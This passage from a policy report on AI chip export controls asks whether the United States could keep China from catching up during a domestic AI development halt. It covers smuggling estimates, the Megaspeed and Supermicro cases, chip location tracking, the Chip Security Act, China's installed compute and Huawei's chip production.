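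The Malaysian government has so far chosen to cooperate. On 18 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply with the US restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A week later, Malaysia advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Such arrangements can be hard for outsiders to detect. The company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

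Suppliers and lenders acted within weeks because they feared losing US business, and they might do the same in a halt. But the chips operators sold would still work for their next owners. Operators could most easily sell to US companies, which are exempt from the five-country licence requirement.

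## Smuggling and diversion

A licence requirement has no effect on a sale that the seller hides from BIS. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to say that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track, according to Quartz. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

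During a US halt, smuggling would matter most if it gave one foreign developer enough chips for a frontier training run. Ten thousand buyers with a dozen chips each could run existing models but would struggle to train a new one together.

### From an ordinary sale to a forbidden user

Diversion often starts with a sale that looks lawful. A front company orders servers and names a permitted user in a permitted country. It then re-exports the servers, or passes them to another company that does.

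CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) distinguishes small-scale from large-scale smuggling. In small-scale smuggling, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In large-scale smuggling, a working cloud company serves as the front, buying directly from server builders or chipmakers and re-exporting part of what it buys. Large-scale smuggling is the greater danger in a halt because it can supply tens of thousands of similar chips.

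Chips are easiest to track at the start of the supply chain, because few companies place orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the chipmaker or server builder knows who they are. Customs officers in transit countries can also check shipments. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, Fortune (2025) reported. Inspectors can later count the chips in a data centre.

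Once the chips are in China, US officials can do very little. Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that are under US export controls, so resellers advertise openly. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Together, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the sellers' numbers unreliable.

Shipping records reveal only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy only a few dozen of the newest servers. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly named, and it considers its figures almost certainly too low.

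BIS can also miss a suspicious buyer that applies for a licence. It approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company whose registered address was empty, according to New York Times reporting cited in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

### Estimates from known cases

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It took figures such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders from press reports, gave each a range of plausible values, and ran many simulations. The median estimate would have been about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent.

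Epoch AI used a similar method for its newer estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It approached the total from two directions:

- For diversion, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted the doubtful cases, and scaled up the result to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median was about 530,000.
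- For resale, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might handle, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median was about 700,000.

The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted compute, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. It accepts that the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list of known diversion cases, and neither had been proven in court when Epoch AI published the estimate.

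### Estimates from trade statistics

In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that China had more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. They track the chip supply chain and have consistently found that factories ship many more chips than data centres outside China appear to have installed. Much of their evidence is private, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Some of the missing chips could be in warehouses, or in data centres whose operators have not disclosed them.

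Their other estimate, at least about $11 billion in 2026, comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The mismatch is therefore evidence of an indirect route, which may be legal.

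The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues calculated the average price per server in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade, which was $350,000 to $450,000. An eight-chip AI server can cost about that much, while ordinary servers usually cost far less. The average rose sharply in 2026 and exceeded the average for servers going to the United States. The researchers concluded that a large share of the trade must be AI servers.

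The price is good evidence that expensive AI hardware is reaching China, but it does not show which chip is inside or whether the exporter had a licence. Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips, and since January 2026 exporters there have been able to ship licensed H200s to China. If the $11 billion includes such shipments, part of it is lawful. The estimate could also be too low, because it misses anything importers did not declare as servers.

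A separate analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (September 2026) compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The two analyses cover different routes, but if both are roughly right, smuggling grew quickly in 2026.

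### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into H100-equivalents

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts represents depends on how much power each one needs. Assume that an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, and that a B200 needs 2 kilowatts and does the work of 2.3 H100s. If all the chips were H100s, the total would be:

1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.1 million H100-equivalents

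If they were all B200s, it would be:

1,500,000 kW ÷ 2 kW × 2.3 ≈ 1.7 million H100-equivalents

A mixture would fall in between. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the power drawn by the chips themselves, both totals would roughly double.

The $11 billion gives a rough check on these totals. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, it would buy 220,000 chips, equivalent to 220,000 H100s if they were H200s or about 500,000 if they were B200s. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 through the end of 2025 gives 0.9 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the lower total for 1.5 gigawatts.

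| Estimate | Period | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Extrapolates from few known cases |
| Epoch AI, known cases | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Unknown detection rate |
| Epoch AI, trade data | 2024–2025 | More than $3 billion | Covers only the Malaysian route |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade data | 2026 | At least about $11 billion | May include lawful trade |
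| Nanos and colleagues, supply chain | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or about 1.1 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents | Relies on private data |

Even 290,000 H100-equivalents, the lowest of the cumulative figures, could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. But the chips are of several types and belong to many owners, and no developer is known to have close to that many smuggled chips in one place.

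### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's largest customers. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

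The remaining 50,000 chips would equal about 111,000 H100s, because most appear to have been newer Blackwell chips. A single developer with all of them could perform 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Nobody has publicly established where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have reached China. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's opaque ownership may include people with ties to China.

US officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Commerce reportedly paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it to act. In November, leaks about Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive drew wide attention to the case and led to him losing his job for eleven days. The Justice Department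 then took the lead in a criminal investigation, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*.

On 23 November, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with goods subject to the EAR, including goods much less advanced than AI chips, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

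Nvidia says it obeyed the law and could not follow every chip. At the December hearing, Huang said that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating. When Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, many servers were still in boxes, where customers often leave them for weeks or months. Huang said Nvidia began to suspect Megaspeed of withholding some boxes from its inspectors. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

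The complexity of the supply chain is a poor excuse here, because Megaspeed was a large customer whose equipment Nvidia had counted. The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. About two years passed between the start of the investigation and the listing, twice as long as the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up with halted US developers. The listing stops only new sales, so it doesn't recover the missing chips.

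### Prosecutions

In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department has accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that went to China, in shipments from April and May 2025, but alleges that most of the servers ended up there. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment became public. The government can therefore act on suspicion well before it can prove a case, which would be essential in a halt.

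A plea deal in another case, against a company called Hao Global, indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. That is nearly as many chips as the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, but in 90 days the H100s could perform only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

The transit countries can bring cases too. Singapore charged three people with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million.

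### Officials and inspections

BIS has little money for this work. According to CNAS, its 2025 budget was $191 million, of which about $55 million was for export enforcement. Smugglers in just three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026, 64 per cent more, and CNAS thought fines would probably cover the cost. A single large case could bring penalties of more than $200 million.

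More staff would help BIS check end users and follow up on suspicious orders, but if the reported pause in the Megaspeed inquiry happened, it was a failure of will that more funding could not fix. CNAS also proposes rewards for whistleblowers and a duty to notify BIS whenever controlled chips are exported, re-exported or change owners. Notification would be especially useful in a halt because BIS could compare a company's purchases with the chips inspectors find, without first reconstructing several years of sales.

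Inspections work only if the inspectors can see everything and the owner cannot prepare. One smuggler's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Nvidia now plans more physical checks of overseas cloud providers (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). But Nvidia would be checking its own customers and could lose sales if it found a problem. A halt would need government inspectors, with the consent of the host country.

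### Checking a chip's location

Location verification can show, without a site visit, that a chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. Southern Malaysia is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China, so a chip in China would take at least 20 milliseconds to answer a server there. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not closer, provided that the reply comes from that chip.

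On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free location software, Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software uses signal delays and server data, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

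Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that this kind of tracking is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

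A smuggler is more likely to disconnect a chip than to let it transmit its location from Shanghai. A missing signal would still be useful, because BIS or Nvidia could ask the registered owner to produce the chip and refuse further sales if the owner could not. But location checks cannot identify the person using a chip, so they would not detect a Chinese developer renting a server in Malaysia.

### The Chip Security Act

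The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for diversion, as far as practicable. Commerce could choose among location signals, on-site audits and other methods.

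The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds makes the association's objection less convincing, at least for basic location checks.

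In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections, because owners can hide evidence if they know when inspectors are coming. Rehman argues for random visits or very short notice. The bill also sets a one-year deadline for chips to carry a tracking mechanism, so if a halt began on the day the bill became law, China might catch up before the requirement took effect. The committee's text applies only when chips are exported or transferred, so it would not cover those that stay where they are.

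In early December 2026, the act was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

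### How a halt would change the smuggling trade

No known estimate covers smuggling during a US halt, but it would probably increase. Chinese developers would have a chance to overtake the Americans, so each additional chip would be worth more to them. If Washington also ended H200 licences and foreign rentals, Chinese developers would have fewer lawful ways to get compute. Both changes would raise the price of smuggled chips.

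Epoch AI thinks that tighter rules in 2023 and 2025 increased the incentive to smuggle chips. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking H20 sales. Black-market demand then appeared to fall when Washington allowed H20 sales again. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $400,000 server may already earn smugglers $200,000 to $400,000 before their costs.

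Chinese companies might buy domestic chips instead. Analysts quoted in Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, expect the stop in H200 shipments to speed up that switch. But they were mainly discussing chips for running existing models. A developer trying to pass the frontier would probably still want Nvidia chips for training.

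A halt could also make chips easier for smugglers to find. US developers that had stopped training might cancel orders or sell equipment, and suppliers with unsold servers would have less reason to question a new customer in Singapore or Dubai. Chip prices would then fall outside China while rising inside it, which would increase smugglers' profit on each chip. This effect would be weaker under a speed limit, or under a full stop if developers used their spare chips to serve customers.

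Enforcement could counteract much of the smuggling and diversion if the government prepared for it. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would increase the ratio of US to Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 to 12. If US compute stayed the same, Chinese developers would have half as much as they otherwise would. Rhodium Group does not say how much of this change would come from stopping smugglers.

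Halted developers' spare chips would be easy to trace at first, since most would be in large American data centres whose owners the government already knew. The law imposing the halt could require those owners to register their chips and get approval before selling any. BIS would then have a list of serial numbers and buyers before the chips left the country. It had no such list for Megaspeed.

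## Chips already in foreign hands

Export controls apply to transactions. BIS can refuse a sale, a re-export or a change of use, but it has nothing to license when a server stays in place and does the same work for the same owner. Chinese developers would therefore keep all the chips they had installed before a US halt began.

### Buying ahead of a control

Buyers stock up on chips when they expect export controls. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year and placed another $4 billion of orders for 2024. BIS restricted the A800 two months later. An A800 is a little under a third as fast as an H100, so the first 100,000 were equivalent to about 31,500 H100s.

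Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending in April 2025, before the new licence requirement took effect. At an assumed price of $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips. Their combined speed would match that of about 57,000 H100s, though the H20 is much better at running models than at training them.

Companies can also store memory. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, four months before BIS began controlling exports of it. A company with enough processors can use that memory to make AI chips long after sales end. The largest reported stock of finished chips is the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

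A halt could give buyers more warning than any of these controls did, because Congress might debate it for months. BIS would have to restrict sales before the debate became serious. Even then, some chips would already be on their way. The November 2026 rule, for example, exempts certain shipments in transit for 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster.

### How much compute China owns

King's rental figures imply that China owns about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is probably too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of its compute, which implies a total of about 2 million at the end of 2025.

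China's share of world compute also implies that it has about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the world had about 20 million. China has about 10 per cent of the total, according to an Epoch AI analysis of customs records from October 2026. The two calculations are not independent, because Epoch AI supplied the data for both.

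Smuggling may account for most of the difference between 1.1 million and 2 million. Epoch AI's count of chips by owner attributed 1.12 million to China, very close to the base that King's figures imply. If that count leaves out smuggled chips, adding 660,000 brings it to about 1.8 million, and ChinaTalk's estimate is higher, at 2.8 million. Two million is therefore a fairly cautious figure for December 2026, especially as China has acquired more chips during the year.

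Much of this hardware is weak. China has 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average. A Chinese developer needs more chips, and more connections between them, to get the same computing power.

### The chips needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and its chips run at 35 per cent of their peak speed. It would need:

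10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 37,000 H100s

That is about a thirtieth of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and less than a fiftieth of 2 million.

The result matters because many frontier models do not need far more than 10^26 FLOP. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many of them "used considerably less". The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

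Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A Chinese developer might therefore need more compute to produce an equally capable model, at least until it found similar methods.

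Anthropic's strongest models may be among the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He gives 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for the model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. The table applies the same calculation to each size.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of 1.1 million | Share of 2 million |
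|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,700 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 111,000 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 557,000 | 51% | 28% |

backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The same is true of a domestic halt. If US developers stopped at a level that takes 10^26 FLOP, China would already have enough chips many times over. If they first trained a model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP and then stopped, a Chinese developer using similar methods would need more than a quarter of its country's compute to match it in 90 days. A later halt would be easier to protect from installed chips, but it would leave US companies holding a more dangerous model.

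### Experiments, customers and scattered hardware

Before a developer completes a frontier model, it tests many ideas on a smaller scale, and some of its large runs fail. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 had gone into experiments rather than the final training of released models. If a Chinese developer used nine times as much compute for experiments as for a final run of 10^26 FLOP, the whole project would take 10^27 FLOP, or about 92,000 H100s running for a year.

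Chinese companies also need chips to serve their customers. ChinaTalk estimates that all of China's AI services, from chatbots to surveillance, require the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips are idle much of the time, so ChinaTalk divides by 55 per cent and gets a minimum of about 431,000. It adds about 128,000 for training. Together, services and training would take up about half of even the 1.1 million.

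If one developer controlled all 128,000 training chips, it could finish the 10^27 FLOP project in under nine months. No Chinese developer is known to have that many, and the large internet companies that bought H200s had each obtained only about 10,000 of them by November 2026. A 10^26 FLOP run using only those H200s would take 11 months and leave none of them free for experiments.

Chinese compute may still be more concentrated than American compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US compute advantage at about 9 to 1 between the two countries, but only about 3.5 to 1 between a leading US company and its Chinese counterpart. If both ratios are right, the Chinese company's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times the US company's share. Beijing could concentrate the chips further by ordering their owners to pool them, a possibility that Parrack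 treats as an objection to slowing US development.

Pooling works best when the chips are at one site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that it has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment. They estimate that it has only about 7 per cent as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. But even if Huawei's chips needed 7.7 kilowatts to do the work of one H100, more than five times what an H100 needs, Horinger could hold 37,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

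Different types of chips are harder to use together. In a conventional training run, fast chips have to wait for slow ones, and software written for Nvidia's chips does not run directly on Huawei's. A developer would probably use its best matching chips for the main run and the rest for other work. Reinforcement learning makes mixed hardware easier to use, because H20s and scattered clusters can generate the trial answers.

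These complications could turn a three-month project into one that takes a year or more. That delay would substantially protect a six-month halt, but it would protect a three-year halt much less, because a developer would have time to repeat failed runs and gradually learn to make different chips work together.

### Large clusters outside China

The five largest US cloud companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Congress could order those companies to refuse frontier training in all their data centres, including the ones abroad. It has no such authority over foreign companies and governments that own their chips.

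Several foreign clusters are close to the size in the worked example. The table counts each Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100s and again assumes 35 per cent of peak speed.

| Cluster | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) and Humain (Saudi Arabia), each | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, approved by the US in November 2025 | 80,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Mistral, France | 18,000 Blackwell chips, announced in June 2025 | 41,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
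| The Japanese provider that serves Tencent | 15,000 B200s | 34,500 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany | About 24,000 Hopper chips | 24,000 | 6.5 × 10^25 |

The Gulf figures are the quantities Washington approved, not the number of chips in operation. JUPITER's operators divide its time among many scientific projects, but if they gave all of it to one developer, even JUPITER could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 140 days.

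Mistral is the only one of these owners whose main business is developing large language models. The Gulf states have the money to recruit a team from a halted American company. They also depend on further US chip approvals, which gives Washington influence over them that it lacks over China.

### How quickly the stock would shrink

Chips fail, and a country that cannot replace them slowly loses compute. One of the best published failure rates comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days, faulty processors interrupted training 148 times and faulty high-bandwidth memory 72 times. Those 220 faults amount to 1.3 for every 100 chips, or about 9 for every 100 over a full year at the same rate.

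Many of those chips probably worked again after a restart or a repair, so 9 per cent may be too high for permanent losses. It may also be too low for old chips, because Meta's were new. A 9 per cent failure rate implies an average life of about 11 years, but in 2025 Alphabet wrote off its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. These periods reflect how long the companies expect the equipment to be worth running, and a Chinese owner with no replacements would keep it for longer.

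If the same fraction of chips fails each year, the remaining stock is:

Chips remaining = chips at the start × (1 − annual failure rate)^years

The table starts with 2 million H100-equivalents. The second of its annual loss rates, 25 per cent, is deliberately high and gives chips an average life of about three and a half years.

| Years without new chips | Stock at 9% a year | Stock at 25% a year |
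|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 million | 1.50 million |
| 3 | 1.51 million | 840,000 |
| 5 | 1.25 million | 470,000 |
| 10 | 780,000 | 110,000 |

Even in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, China would have enough chips for three simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. The formula overstates the number of working chips in later years, since chips are likely to fail faster as they wear out. For the first three years, however, any realistic failure rate leaves far more chips than one such run needs. Larger runs are more sensitive to the failure rate. At 25 per cent a year, the stock would fall below the 557,000 chips needed for a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP after about four and a half years.

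A country whose stock is frozen also falls behind countries that keep buying. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If US compute grew at that rate while China's stayed the same, Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 would become about 30 to 1 within a year. This lead would help a lot under a speed limit, because US developers could use the extra chips to stay ahead, but much less in a full stop.

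### Legal powers over exported chips

As the November 2026 rule shows, BIS can require a licence when the owner of an exported chip passes it to another user in the same country or puts it to a new use.

BIS has the least power over a foreign owner that keeps using its chips as it already does. If a Chinese company bought H200s under a valid licence and was already training models on them, it could continue after US developers stopped. BIS can revoke the licence to prevent further shipments, but that would not bring back the chips. It could also write a rule that treats training above a certain size as a restricted use, though lawyers would probably contest applying it to work that began before the rule existed.

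US law restricts smuggled chips more tightly. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to use, service, finance or move a controlled item that they know was exported illegally. A company in Shanghai that knowingly trains a model on smuggled H100s therefore violates US law for as long as it uses them. BIS cannot send inspectors to stop the company, but it can penalise a bank, supplier or repair company that has business in the United States.

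Washington could also try to make installed chips harder to maintain. Replacement AI chips already need a licence for China, and according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule covers software and technology associated with the chips it controls. BIS could use similar language to stop Nvidia from providing updates and technical help to any data centre that trained frontier models. Ordinary parts such as fans, cables and power supplies are harder to deny, because Chinese manufacturers also make them.

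Owners could keep their chips running for a long time without Nvidia's help. Software that works today will still work after updates stop, and engineers can take parts from broken servers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, one of them at a rate of up to 500 a month. That company could repair at most 6,000 a year at that rate, while a 9 per cent failure rate would disable 180,000 H100-equivalents in the first year. The repair trade would need to grow a great deal to offset the losses, though a halt would give repairers a strong incentive to expand.

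### Disabling chips remotely

Some researchers propose building chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their permission. In one version, called offline licensing, the chip carries a counter and a cryptographic key. The regulator issues a signed code that allows a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and slows or stops when the allowance runs out. The chip needs no internet connection because the owner can enter the next code by hand.

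James Petrie published a design in 2024 that would do this through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, so manufacturers might not need to redesign the hardware. But the owner has the chip and can spend months looking for a flaw, and can also refuse a firmware update. These problems make the design of little use against chips already in China.

No AI chip on general sale is known to have a kill switch. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspected security risks in its H20 chip. The Chip Security Act would not require chips to have a kill switch.

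If every AI chip sold from 2027 needed a working licence, chips sold earlier would still run without one. At an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, three quarters of those older chips would still be running three years later. Licensing would be more useful in places where Washington expects to keep selling chips. If licences expired every month, the US government could stop frontier training in Abu Dhabi or Johor within a few weeks, without sending an inspector. It could also shut down computers that hospitals, banks and ministries there had come to rely on, and some buyers would choose slower chips to avoid that risk.

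## How many AI chips China can make for itself

Once foreign companies stop selling AI chips to China, the growth of its computing power depends on its own factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output for the year, but about 24 times the 37,000 H100-equivalents that a developer needs for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

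Most of these chips would be poorly suited to training or hard to replace. About half have slow memory, and another third use foreign memory from stockpiles or smugglers. Only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China.

### Design and fabrication

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. It is also weaker than Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, which is worth about 0.8 H100s, judging by Epoch AI's totals. Many 910Cs contained processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) made by TSMC in Taiwan. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, a Shanghai company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

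Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960. The training version, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). That is three quarters earlier than first planned, but Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Among the other Chinese companies that design AI chips, Cambricon had a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. It needs the same scarce factory capacity and memory as Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware.

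SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits with older deep ultraviolet ones, exposing the same layer several times. The extra steps take time and create more chances for defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Tom's Hardware places SMIC's process in the 7-nanometre class, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the denser 5-nanometre class this decade.

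The share of dies that work is called the yield. If defects fall at random across the silicon, larger dies are more likely to contain one:

Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, the 910C's dies, which are about 665 mm², would have a yield of 18 per cent. The 950's dies are about 400 mm² and would have a yield of 35 per cent. This is probably why Huawei made them smaller, even though doing so reduced performance somewhat.

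Even with yields this low, SMIC could probably make more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. About 140 of the 950's dies fit on a wafer, and each chip needs two. If Huawei had a third of the 2026 capacity, it would get:

20,000 wafers × 12 months × 140 dies × 0.35 ÷ 2 ≈ 5.9 million chips a year

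That is almost four times its estimated output. Phone chips and other designers' AI chips compete for the same production lines, but memory supply limits output more.

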